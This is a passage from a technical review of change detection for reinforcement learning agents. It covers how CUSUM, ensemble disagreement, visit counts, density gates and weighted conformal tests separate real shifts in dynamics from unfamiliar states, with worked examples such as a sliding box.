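If the beliefs are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the beliefs predict, the Bayes factor averages 1 on unchanged dynamics. After 98 Ls, for instance, another L has probability 0.99 and a factor of 0.505, and an R has probability 0.01 and a factor of 50, so each contributes one half to the average. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. A threshold of 20 on a single observation therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in every state, whether it has 98 recorded visits or one.

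This detector would miss almost every change in an unfamiliar region. With one recorded L, the factor after k Rs in a row is (k + 2)/2, so it takes 38 Rs to reach 20. With no recorded visits, it never reaches 20. The calculation is correct, since the data do not support an alarm. But faults often drive an agent into unfamiliar states, as they did in the lunar lander benchmark. In those states, the discount grows as the consequences of the fault grow. The detector therefore has to catch such a fault within a few steps of its onset, while the agent is still in familiar states.

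### MBCD and the running sum

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) describes a working system that includes much of this, called MBCD (model-based reinforcement learning context detection). A context is a period with fixed dynamics and a fixed reward function. For each context it has encountered, MBCD trains an ensemble to predict the next state and the reward, then combines the members' predictions into a single Gaussian. Its variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so when the members disagree, a prediction error is weaker evidence that the context has changed.

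MBCD accumulates evidence with a version of CUSUM, the classical running-sum test. Let p₀ be the probability density that the current context's model gave to the observed transition, and p₁ the density under some alternative. At each step

L = log(p₁/p₀), W ← max(0, W + L),

and the detector fires when W exceeds a threshold h. If the models are right, L is negative on average before a change and positive after it, so W stays near zero and then climbs. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm.

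For a context met before, the stored ensemble supplies p₁. A new context has no model yet, so MBCD uses a Gaussian with the current variance whose mean lies δ standard deviations away from whatever the agent has just observed. For a single coordinate, this gives

L = (z² − δ²)/2,

where z² is the normalised residual. The test for a new context is therefore a running sum of normalised residuals, and it climbs when they stay above δ².

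Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a simulated two-legged runner with joint failures, headwinds and new target speeds. The running sums typically crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. MBCD treated the wind as part of the ordinary context because the wind barely altered the transitions. When the context switched every 25 steps, MBCD's rewards stayed close to those of an ideal agent that was told of each switch immediately. The experiments did not separately measure false alarms in rarely visited states.

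### What the false-alarm bound assumes

If p₀ and p₁ are the true distributions before and after the change, setting h = |log α| guarantees an average of at least 1/α steps before a false alarm. Alegre and colleagues used h = 100, which corresponds to an α of about 10⁻⁴³.

The guarantee rests on p₀ being right. Bounds of this type need the average of exp(L) to be at most 1 before any change, a condition that *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) states explicitly for a related test. When p₀ is the true law, exp(L) is a likelihood ratio whose average is 1, just like the Bayes factor. (MBCD's alternative for a new context moves with each observation, so the bound does not strictly cover it even then, but for δ = 2 the loss is negligible.) When p₀ is wrong, the average step of the running sum on unchanged dynamics is

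KL(P, p₀) − KL(P, p₁),

where P is the true law and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution is from the truth. W therefore climbs without any change wherever the alternative happens to lie closer to the truth than the learned model does. In a rarely visited state this can easily happen. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) extends the theory of CUSUM to scores that are not true log-likelihood ratios, but no choice of score helps if its average before the change is positive.

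Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that MBCD estimates its models from samples. As a safeguard, they keep the detector off during a warm-up period in each new context and use the ensemble's disagreement to judge when the models are ready. The warm-up applies to the context as a whole rather than to each state, so if the agent first reaches a state long after the warm-up, only the epistemic variance v keeps a coverage error there from raising an alarm. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, replacing likelihood ratios with a nonparametric form of CUSUM because its agent does not know the transition laws.

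The bound fails even if v is correct, because the running sum treats coverage error as fresh noise at every step. Suppose that across many unfamiliar regions the coverage error in one coordinate is normally distributed with variance v, and that v is much larger than the noise. In about one region in 22, the error exceeds two epistemic standard deviations. With δ = 2, W then rises at nearly every step while the agent stays there and eventually crosses any threshold. A detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴³ per step therefore raises a false alarm in about one unfamiliar region in 22, provided the agent stays long enough. The Bayes factor for three Rs avoided this because its prediction was revised after each R. MBCD retrains its networks at intervals, which has a similar effect, but a detector with a frozen model has no such correction.

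The discount also slows detection of real changes. If v is negligible, a shift to a known alternative three noise standard deviations away adds an average of 4.5 to W per step, so W reaches 100 after about 22 steps. If the epistemic standard deviation is ten times the noise standard deviation, reaching 100 takes about 2,200 steps.

### Agreement on a wrong prediction

The problems above come from using v carelessly. More often, v itself is wrong, because ensemble members can agree closely on a prediction that is far from the truth.

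In the sliding box example, we can draw random resamples with replacement from 1,000 recorded pushes at speeds between 0 and 1, and fit a straight line to each resample. At speed 2, the lines predict slides that scatter around 1.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, but the box slides 4. Even if the model also counts the lines' typical misfit on the recorded pushes, about 0.075, as noise, the combined standard deviation is only 0.076. The residual of 2.167 is therefore 28 standard deviations, and the normalised residual is about 810. With δ = 2, this one push would add about 400 to MBCD's running sum, four times the threshold, even though the table has not changed. Recording more pushes from the same range only brings the lines closer together, and with 10,000 pushes the standard deviation of their predictions falls to 0.005.

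The lines agree because they all treat the slide as a linear function of speed. Disagreement can reveal only possibilities that at least one member of the ensemble represents. Adding a quadratic would produce a large disagreement at speed 2, where the quadratic predicts 4. But an ensemble made up only of quadratics would agree on 4 even in world B, where the unseen rough strip stops the box at 2.5.

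Neural networks are far more flexible than lines, but the members of an ensemble normally share their architecture, training method and most of their data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks learned to predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash. In one test run, their predictions were so close together and their errors so similar that the true value fell inside the ensemble's band of two standard deviations only 5% of the time, compared with about 95% for a calibrated band. Coverage reached 65–67% in three other runs, but only because one network had trained less well than the rest, which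 widened the band.

### Disagreement as a guide to error in dynamics models

Several studies from 2026 have measured how well disagreement between members tracks a dynamics model's error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. For one-step predictions, the average error was 8.3 times the members' spread, and only 16% of errors lay within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. One reason is that the five members share 89% of their parameters. In models that Singh trained from scratch, the squared error on held-out data was 7.6 times what the spread implied when the members shared a network, and 2.6 times when they were trained independently. This comparison used only four trajectories, but it suggests that sharing explains much of the gap. Some of the rest may be what Singh calls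 model inadequacy, which is error that the spread between members cannot measure.

A change detector could still work if the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere, because calibration would raise the threshold to match. But the spread needs to be larger where the error is larger. The robot's ensemble did this well, with a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.83 one step ahead and 0.90 over 100 steps. However, all the data came from one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, so the result is little evidence of how the ensemble would do in unfamiliar regions. Even on familiar data, a single correction factor might not be enough. After Singh rescaled the spread to give the right coverage at one standard deviation, two standard deviations covered only 84% of errors at 100 steps, instead of 95%. Large errors were more common than a Gaussian predicts, and they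 are the errors that matter when setting a detector's threshold.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested an ensemble further from its training data. Its five models of a simulated runner predicted an encoding of future camera images. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a follow-up test, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data. An alarm that used this ensemble's disagreement to discount errors would therefore lose the discount far from the training data, where it was supposed to help.

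In the same study, Vakalis found correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 in two other families of models, over situations and actions that included departures from the usual policy. The collapse therefore does not occur in every model, and it may depend on the type of model as much as on the distance from the data.

When a detector predicts many steps ahead, the model's uncertainty can also fall while its error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied models that compress camera images into an internal state and then predict that state repeatedly without new observations. From unfamiliar starting points, the ensemble's members disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards internal states well covered by the training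 data, where the members agree. In a model that worked directly on physical measurements, by contrast, uncertainty rose as the predictions became unstable.

Berger and colleagues consider disagreement reliable for a single step, but their experiment could not have shown otherwise, because they picked the unfamiliar starting points by looking for high disagreement. This excluded any unfamiliar state on which the ensemble members wrongly agreed. Finding such states requires both recordings of what happens in them and a measure of unfamiliarity that does not come from the ensemble. Once an engineer has those recordings, the forward model can train on them too, and the discount is no longer needed in that region.

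## Conditioning the alarm on visit counts and data density

Ensemble disagreement shows only indirectly where data is sparse. A detector can check more directly by counting the recorded transitions at the current state and action, or by measuring the distance to the nearest one. It can then use that coverage to interpret the prediction error. Coverage and error can each be high or low, which gives four cases, and the sliding box provides an example of each.

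| Data near the state and action | Error | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Small | Speed 0.5, friction unchanged | The old law still holds there, to within the noise |
| Dense | Large | Speed 0.5, friction fell to a tenth | The dynamics have changed, unless a rare random outcome occurred |
| Sparse | Small | Speed 2, friction doubled | Almost nothing |
| Sparse | Large | Speed 2, friction unchanged | No verdict on the dynamics |

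When a large error occurs where training data is sparse, a detector can report only that the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. Engineers who diagnose machine faults have the same problem. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), which trained networks on an engine's normal behaviour, warns that a large residual can mean either a fault or an operating mode missing from the training data.

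### Weighting errors by visits

RL-CD, the method that da Silva and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, builds visit counts into the score. It keeps several partial models of the environment and switches to whichever currently predicts best. Each model is a table of estimated transition probabilities P̂(s'|s,a), with a count N(s,a) of visits that stops rising at a maximum M. The weight on an observation is

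c(s,a) = (N(s,a)/M)².

This multiplies a measure of how well the table predicted the observed next state s',

q = 1 − Σₖ (1[k = s'] − P̂(k|s,a))²,

where k runs over all states, and 1[k = s'] is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The value of q is 1 if the table gave the observed state a probability of 1, and −1 if it gave that probability to a different state. (RL-CD can include a similar term for the reward.) Each model's running score E then moves a fraction ρ of the way towards the weighted value,

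E ← E + ρ(c·q − E),

and the agent starts a new model when even the best E falls below a set minimum.

With M = 20, a state with one visit gets a weight of 0.0025, a state with ten visits gets 0.25, and a state with twenty gets 1. For a table of averages, the normalised residual would multiply a squared error by n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one visit and 0.91 after ten. RL-CD therefore discounts sparse data much more than noise alone would justify. Some extra discounting makes sense when a state has many possible successors, because most of them are still unseen after ten visits.

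A state with no recorded visits contributes zero, halfway between the scores for a perfect prediction and the worst possible one, so a run of such states pulls E towards zero whatever happens in them. If the minimum is below zero, unvisited states alone can never make the agent start a new model. They can still weaken evidence from earlier steps. With ρ = 0.1, ten steps through them shrink E to 35% of its previous value.

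RL-CD also keeps counting visits and updating its table while the agent runs. If the dynamics at a state changed before the agent first went there, the table learns the new dynamics and RL-CD raises no alarm. The two-worlds argument implies that a better rule would need a further assumption about the dynamics.

Counting visits only works if states recur. A simulated cart that balances a pole has a state of four numbers, and dividing each into ten bins gives 10,000 cells, which is manageable. Haider and colleagues' robot arm has 25 numbers for the state and four for the action, so the same division would give 10²⁹ cells, nearly all empty. For such systems, engineers measure distance or density instead.

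### Gates that mute alarms outside the data

A gate can block the verdict "changed dynamics" where the training data is too sparse. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) built one for industrial machines in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*. An ensemble of networks predicts a sensor reading, and the system first checks the epistemic variance of the prediction. If that variance exceeds a limit, the system reports "out of range" and ignores the residual. Otherwise, it reports "fault detected" if the residual exceeds 2.58 predicted standard deviations, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, and "no conclusion" if it does not. The variance limit is the largest epistemic variance on the training data after removing the top 1% of values.

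Mohammadi and colleagues prefer a missed alarm to a false one because their diagnosis works by elimination. A missed alarm leaves every possible fault under consideration, whereas a false alarm can rule out the true explanation. This argument is weaker for a robot that may have to stop at once. If a real fault takes the robot outside its training data, the detector reports only "out of range", and an engineer who treats such reports as harmless will miss the fault.

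A gate only needs the ensemble's disagreement to be larger outside the training data than inside it, while the normalised residual needs the disagreement to match the size of the error. The straight lines fitted to the sliding box disagreed far too little at speed 2 to reflect their error, but the variance between them was still nearly eight times the highest value in the recorded range. Mohammadi and colleagues' limit depends only on that comparison, so their gate would correctly report "out of range". Even this weaker requirement can fail, as in the simulated runner that Vakalis tested with random actions, where disagreement and error were unrelated.

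An engineer can also build the gate from the data alone, using the distance to the nearest recorded transition. An earlier version of Mohammadi and colleagues' framework used a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary around the training data, and rejected every residual outside it. They replaced the support vector machine partly because such boundaries may be unreliable when the data has many dimensions.

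If data fills a space of D dimensions evenly, halving the typical distance to the nearest recording takes 2ᴰ times as much data. For the arm's 29 numbers, that is about 540 million times. In practice, less extra data is needed, because a trained policy keeps the arm close to a few routes. If the data effectively varies in only five dimensions, the factor is 32, but an agent that leaves those routes can do so in any of the 29 dimensions.

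The November 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues includes two detectors that score only how unusual a state is. One uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each recorded state and adds the bumps together. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which treats the data as a single Gaussian and measures the distance from its mean, scaled by the spread in each direction. The kernel estimate did better in the two environments with six and eight state dimensions. It did worse in the four with 17 or more, with an AUROC of 0.666 against 0.959 on a simulated humanoid with 45. The more flexible method therefore lost its advantage about where one would expect, although these figures measure fault detection, not the accuracy of the density, and the environments differ in other ways.

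The Mahalanobis distance, which relies on a single Gaussian, can misjudge where data is dense. In the mislabelled clean episodes of the lunar lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, later states looked more unusual than earlier ones by Mahalanobis distance (AUROC about 0.66) but less unusual by kernel density (AUROC 0.376). This is probably because a landed craft sits still in a position that appears many times in the recordings but is far from the average of the whole flight. A gate based on the Mahalanobis distance could then suppress alarms where data is most plentiful.

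By kernel density, later states in those clean episodes were more common than earlier ones, which counts against thin coverage as the main reason PEDM's errors grew later in the episodes. A brief touchdown could still be rare, though, and disagreement within an ensemble did rise later in the episodes.

Any measure of data density has to cover actions as well as states. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) examined a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle using camera images. The training data contained many positions close to the obstacle but no crashes, so the only steering commands recorded there were ones that kept the vehicle safe. These commands varied little, and the model could not properly learn the effects of others. A gate based on positions alone would class this region as dense, and would therefore attribute a bad prediction after an untried steering command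 to changed dynamics.

### Unusual operating points and broken relations

Industrial process monitoring has long used separate charts for unusual conditions and for readings that no longer fit together. Both use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which normal readings vary most. The first chart plots Hotelling's T², which measures how far a new reading lies from the centre along those directions, in units of the normal spread. The second plots the squared prediction error (SPE), which *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) defines as the squared distance between the reading and its projection onto those directions.

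Suppose a flow and a pressure always rise and fall together, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reading of (5, 5) means the plant is running unusually hard. It is five standard deviations from the centre, so T² is 25, but the two values still match, so the SPE is 0. A reading of (1, −1) has a T² of 0 and an SPE of 2. Neither value is unusual, but they no longer rise and fall together.

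*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the two statistics as complementary and often used together. In *funcharts* (2022), a software package for such charts, an alarm sounds when either statistic passes its limit, and each chart gets half of the permitted false-alarm rate. To find the cause, an engineer has to check which chart raised the alarm.

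This works as long as the old relation continues in a straight line beyond the recorded range, but the box's slide distance does not increase linearly with release speed. For pairs of release speed and slide distance recorded at speeds between 0 and 1, a model with one principal direction gives a T² of at most about 4 and an SPE of at most about 0.016. The slide of 4 units at speed 2, on the unchanged table, gives a T² of 80 and an SPE of 2.16. The slide of 2.5 units at speed 0.5, after friction fell to a tenth, gives a T² of 14 and an SPE of 2.27. Both charts raise an alarm in both cases, so together they do not distinguish the unfamiliar speed from the changed friction.

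The trouble is partly that T² here includes the outcome, so a long slide counts as unusual even when the push was ordinary. A familiarity measure that uses only the release speed puts speed 2 more than five standard deviations from the mean and speed 0.5 exactly at the mean. For a forward-model detector, this means measuring coverage from the state s and action a alone, and using the next state only in the residual. The engineer can then tell that the fast push was unfamiliar, but still not whether the table has changed.

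### Separate thresholds and their data needs

Another approach leaves the residual unchanged and gives each region of the state space its own threshold, set higher where clean errors are larger. If every region had plenty of calibration data, this would control each individual false-alarm rate α(s,a) and not just the average.

The limit on this approach comes from simple counting. A conformal p-value is the rank of a new score among n calibration scores,

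p = (1 + k)/(n + 1),

where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. If the new score comes from the same source as the others, p falls to α or below at most a fraction α of the time. But even a score larger than all n has p = 1/(n + 1). An alarm at the 1% level therefore needs at least 99 calibration scores in the region, and one at the 5% level needs 19. A region with four scores has a smallest possible p-value of 0.2, so its alarm can never fire, however large the error.

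In the November comparison, Mittag and colleagues had 20 clean episodes per policy for setting thresholds. Lunar lander episodes last up to 500 steps, which gives at most 10,000 scores, so a region must take up about 1% of all steps to collect 99 scores. Successive steps also resemble each other, so 99 scores from a single visit carry much less information than 99 from separate episodes. Only well-covered regions can therefore support their own thresholds. An engineer could pool all the rarely visited regions and calibrate them together, but this would again control only their average false-alarm rate, not the rate in each region. Regions that the agent never visited would still contribute no scores.

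A detector can avoid the counting limit by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring* (2024) calculates T² with a separate variance for each time point and sets the alarm threshold with a formula that assumes Gaussian data and gives a higher threshold when there are fewer recordings. For a single coordinate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations with very many recordings and about 6.5 with four. The detector can therefore raise an alarm in a region with four recordings, but only for a very large error, and the 1% rate is accurate only to the extent that the Gaussian assumption holds far out in the tail.

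### Calibration by timestep and the occupancy score

Mittag and colleagues' November study is the most thorough test so far of calibration by episode phase, and it also tested a measure of familiarity. The six environments were the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running bodies and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In each, the researchers independently trained ten policies and fitted all fifteen detectors afresh for each policy, using 30 clean episodes. They compared each score after the start of a fault with the score at the same timestep of a clean episode that began identically. To avoid favouring any detector, they set the severity of the faults before running them. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed this screening. The main results cover the only four faults that passed in all six environments.

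Their method, action-conditioned transition irreversibility or ACTI, starts from a raw statistic i. This is the difference between the log-likelihoods of the forward and backward models or, in the forward-only version, just the negative log-likelihood. At timestep t the calibrated score is

z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at that timestep over 20 further clean episodes. The detector averages z over the last 20 steps and applies one threshold throughout. With only 20 scores per timestep, separate rank-based thresholds could not have gone below a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. Standardising and then pooling avoids this, on the assumption that the standardised scores have the same distribution at every timestep.

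ACTI averaged an AUROC of 0.958. Its lead over PEDM was widest for the mildest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. The researchers also measured each component's contribution.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrating by timestep instead of overall | +0.009 | −16.4 |
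| Giving the models the action as well as the state | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding an occupancy score | −0.001 | +4.7 |

Calibrating by timestep shortened the detection delay far more than it improved AUROC. This is plausible because a single threshold has to be high enough for the phases with the largest clean errors, which makes it too high for the rest. The AUROC gain was small partly because the test already compares scores from the same timestep.

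The calibration did not remove all the drift, since ACTI was still among the eight detectors that separated the mislabelled steps of clean episodes. Matching the mean and spread at each step evidently left other differences. A timestep can also substitute for a region only if the policy reaches similar states at similar times. If an agent explores elsewhere in the middle of an episode, its errors will be compared with those from states far from its own.

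The occupancy score is the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action from the clean data. Mittag and colleagues included it to detect when an agent has entered unfamiliar states where its transitions remain predictable. On its own, it ranked tenth of the fifteen detectors, with an AUROC of 0.862. Adding it to ACTI with equal weight raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.966 in the two-link pendulum environment but lowered it slightly in the other five.

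The researchers added occupancy to the score, so an unfamiliar state made an alarm more likely, whereas a gate makes it less likely. Three of the four faults also corrupted only the recorded observations. Setting a sensor reading to zero, for example, produces both a strange state and a strange transition, and the transition score already catches the fault. The result shows that unfamiliarity added little to a good transition score for these faults, but not that coverage is irrelevant. Whether dividing the score by some measure of coverage would reduce false alarms in thinly covered regions remains untested.

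### Unfamiliar states as evidence of a shift

The main objection to gates and visit weights is that they discard evidence. When a real shift drives the agent into unfamiliar states, as the stuck engine control did in the lunar lander benchmark, the unfamiliarity is evidence of a shift.

The November study contains a stronger example, in a fault that changes the transitions themselves by enlarging every change of state. In Breakout, the Mahalanobis distance of the state reached an AUROC of 0.835 on this fault, compared with 0.727 for PEDM, which checks the transitions. For the same kind of fault in the lunar lander, the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance at 0.520, while PEDM reached 0.790. A gate would therefore discard a great deal of evidence in Breakout and almost none in the lunar lander.

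An unfamiliar state is stronger evidence of a fault when a healthy agent rarely meets one. Suppose a faulty agent is in unfamiliar states on 60% of its steps, and a healthy agent with a fixed policy on 5%. Observing an unfamiliar state then multiplies the odds of a fault by 12. If the healthy agent is exploring and spends half its steps in unfamiliar states, the factor falls to 1.2. The gate therefore suits an exploring agent, because it discards almost no evidence, but with a fixed policy it discards useful evidence.

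A detector can recover some of the lost evidence from the order of events. A sudden fault usually occurs while the agent is in a familiar state, so large errors appear in dense regions before the agent reaches unfamiliar states, whereas an exploring agent typically enters unfamiliar states after a run of small errors. A detector could therefore keep an alarm active once a dense region has triggered it, even if the agent then moves beyond the training data. This would not help with a slow fault whose early errors stay below the threshold, or with an agent that starts its episode in an unfamiliar state, like the arm whose box lay near the edge of the table.

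### Reading changed routes as drift

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) goes to the opposite extreme from a gate. It uses no forward model and treats a change in the sequence of visited states as the evidence of drift, its term for a change in the transition law or the reward. Its main measures are edit distances. The simplest, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of states into another.

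Lee and Shim tested the idea in a maze of 25 squares, where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. They ran an agent with a fixed policy for 1,000 episodes and measured each episode's distance from the best route. They then perturbed the transition probabilities, ran the agent again, and applied a t-test to the two sets of distances. Three of their ten measures detected the change in all eight perturbed conditions, four with a deterministic policy and four with a random one. None of the ten gave a false alarm when the maze stayed the same.

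The reasoning is sound for a fixed policy. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The agent then moves from s to s' with probability

P^π(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a).

If P^π changes while π stays the same, the transition law P must have changed. But when an agent explores, π varies, so P^π can change even if P does not.

The maze shows how large the effect can be. The best route runs along the top row before turning down towards the goal. Suppose an exploring agent instead goes straight down the left side and then along the goal's row, without slipping. This route is just as long, but it shares only its first and last squares with the best one, so the Levenshtein distance between them is 6. Lee and Shim average the distance over the stretches that begin at each successive square, which gives about 3.4. In their experiments with the deterministic policy,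 the average was 2.65 in the original maze and between 2.19 and 3.05 in the perturbed ones. Taking this other route through an unchanged maze would look more abnormal than any of the real changes.

In their second experiment, with a cart that balances a pole, Lee and Shim trained a new policy for each value of gravity or pole length and compared episodes from neighbouring values, so the policy and the dynamics changed together. Two of the measures detected all 14 changes, but they may have been responding to the change in policy, because two separately trained policies may take different paths even under the same gravity. Lee and Shim report no test in which the environment stayed the same and the policy deliberately changed, which is the case that matters for an exploring agent. A valid test for that case has to compare the next states that follow the same state and action, rather than whole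 paths.

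## Testing for a changed transition law when the visited states differ

Statisticians have studied this kind of comparison for other purposes, and their tests come with guarantees on false alarms that a plain threshold lacks. Write P₀(s'|s,a) for the transition law during training and P₁(s'|s,a) for the law at deployment. As before, d(s,a) is how often each state-action pair occurs in the calibration set. Write d*(s,a) for how often it occurs at deployment. The null hypothesis, which a test tries to refute, is that

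P₁(s'|s,a) = P₀(s'|s,a) for all s' and for every pair (s,a) that the agent meets.

The hypothesis places no condition on the visitation distributions d and d*, so an exploring agent can change its distribution a great deal without making the hypothesis false.

In statistical terms, the state-action pair is the input and the next state is the response. Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while concept shift is a change in the distribution of the response for a given input. The null hypothesis allows covariate shift and rules out concept shift. Starting an ordinary box near the edge of the table causes only covariate shift. A heavier box causes both, because it changes the response to a given input and also brings the arm into unusual states.

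Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, add the condition that any input that can occur in one sample can also occur in the other. If an input can occur in only one sample, the transition law for that input in the other sample could be anything, as in the two-worlds argument.

If we pool the two sets of transitions and label each transition as calibration or deployment, the null hypothesis holds exactly when s' is independent of the label given s and a. In other words, once the state and action are known, the next state provides no further information about the transition's origin. When friction falls to a tenth of its original value, independence fails at release speed 0.5, where a slide of 2.5 units shows that the push came from deployment.

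### A limit on all such tests

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of hypotheses of this form. Suppose the conditioning variables, here s and a, are continuous, and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. Then its chance of detecting any violation is also at most α, however much data there is. A 5% test with that guarantee would have at most a 5% chance of detecting a box twenty times heavier.

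Their proof treats the origin of each observation as random, but an engineer usually fixes the two sample sizes in advance. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, built on that proof to extend the theorem to fixed sample sizes.

Continuous values practically never repeat, so the data contain at most one next state for each exact state and action. Suppose the friction has changed, and someone replaces all the digits after the tenth decimal place of each recorded release speed with the digits of the distance the box slid. No speed changes by more than a billionth, but a single rule now gives the distance in both samples, because it can be read from the later digits of the speed. The null hypothesis of no change therefore holds. A test could look for this particular code, but there are infinitely many codes, and a test that guards against all of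 them can no longer detect the real change. Shah and Peters show that some changed distributions differ from every unchanged one by a fixed minimum amount, so their proof needs a random mixture of codes to imitate these changed distributions.

This theorem applies even where data is dense, unlike the two-worlds argument, which concerned places without data. It is less troubling in practice, because engineers don't expect friction to depend on the eleventh decimal place of a speed. Several assumptions exclude such laws and so restore the power of a test. Lee and colleagues mention smoothness. If the states and actions take only a few values, as in a small maze, an engineer can compare the next states separately for each state-action pair. Shah and Peters also note that the problem becomes testable when one of the two conditional distributions is known. Here that means either the old transition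 law, which an accurate simulator would supply, or the probability of each origin given s and a.

They also propose a test that needs only reasonably good estimates of both. For each transition, it multiplies two errors. The first is the forward model's residual. The second is the origin label, 1 for deployment and 0 for calibration, minus an estimate of p, the share of transitions at that state and action that come from deployment. The test then checks whether the products average zero. Let b again be the forward model's error under the old law and D the shift in the mean next state. If the estimate of p is right, a state-action pair contributes on average

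p(1 − p)(b + D) + (1 − p)(0 − p)b = p(1 − p)D.

The model's error b cancels out. At speed 0.5, with equal numbers of pushes from each origin and friction at a tenth, the average product is 2.25/4, or about 0.56. At speed 2, where every push comes from deployment, p is 1 and the contribution is zero whether or not the table has changed.

If the dynamics are unchanged but the estimate of p is off by e, a bias of −e·b remains, so a false alarm requires both models to be wrong in the same place. Shah and Peters prove that the test is valid for large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. However, the test detects only changes in the mean, and changes of opposite sign in different regions can cancel.

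### Reweighting the calibration scores

A more common approach keeps the detector's score and corrects the calibration. It uses the density ratio w(s,a) = d*(s,a)/d(s,a), which is how much more often a pair occurs at deployment than in the calibration set. The ordinary conformal p-value counts the calibration scores v₁, …, vₙ equally. For a new score v, the weighted version is

p = (Σ wᵢ·1[vᵢ ≥ v] + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w),

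where wᵢ is the density ratio at the i-th calibration transition and w the ratio at the new one.

To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the new transition in among the calibration transitions. If the transition law is unchanged, we can tell the new one apart only by how typical its state and action are of deployment. Each transition is therefore the new one with probability proportional to its density ratio, so p falls to α or below on at most a fraction α of steps. This guarantee is still an average over regions, but now weighted by the deployment frequencies d* instead of d.

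Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration transitions lie near the edge of the table, and the agent now spends half its time there. The density ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 near the edge and 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, elsewhere. Now suppose a new transition near the edge scores higher than every calibration transition from elsewhere but lower than five of the ten from the edge. The ordinary p-value is 6/1,001, or 0.006, which would raise an alarm at the 1% level. The weighted p-value is (5 × 50 + 50)/1,050, or 0.29, which would not.

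In practice the engineer has to estimate the ratio, usually with a classifier that learns to tell deployment pairs from calibration pairs. If it gives a pair a probability η of coming from deployment, the estimate is

ŵ = η/(1 − η) × (number of calibration pairs)/(number of deployment pairs).

With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the edge has 500 from deployment and 10 from calibration. A good classifier would output η = 500/510, or about 0.98, there, so the estimated ratio would be 50, which is the correct value.

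### What large weights cost

The weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measure this with a standard formula for the effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, ten of the 1,000 calibration transitions account for half the total weight. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 25,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/25,250, or about 40.

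The weighted p-value is at least w/(Σ wᵢ + w), even when the residual is larger than every calibration score. Near the edge this minimum is 50/1,050, or 0.048, so no error there can raise an alarm at the 1% level. Without weights, the minimum would be 1/(n+1), or 0.001.

The usual way to avoid such a floor is to multiply the new transition's own weight in the numerator by a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The p-value of a very large error near the edge is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.048. It is below 0.01 only 21% of the time, so whether the method detects a broken arm depends largely on the random draw.

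Hennhöfer and Preisach compared these methods on nine standard anomaly-detection datasets. On a breast cancer dataset with 178 training records, the version without randomisation found 28% of the anomalies when it ignored the weights and none when it used them. The randomised version found 44% without the weights and 9% with them, but without the weights it made more false discoveries than the target allowed. On a chemistry dataset with 1,482 training records, every method found every anomaly.

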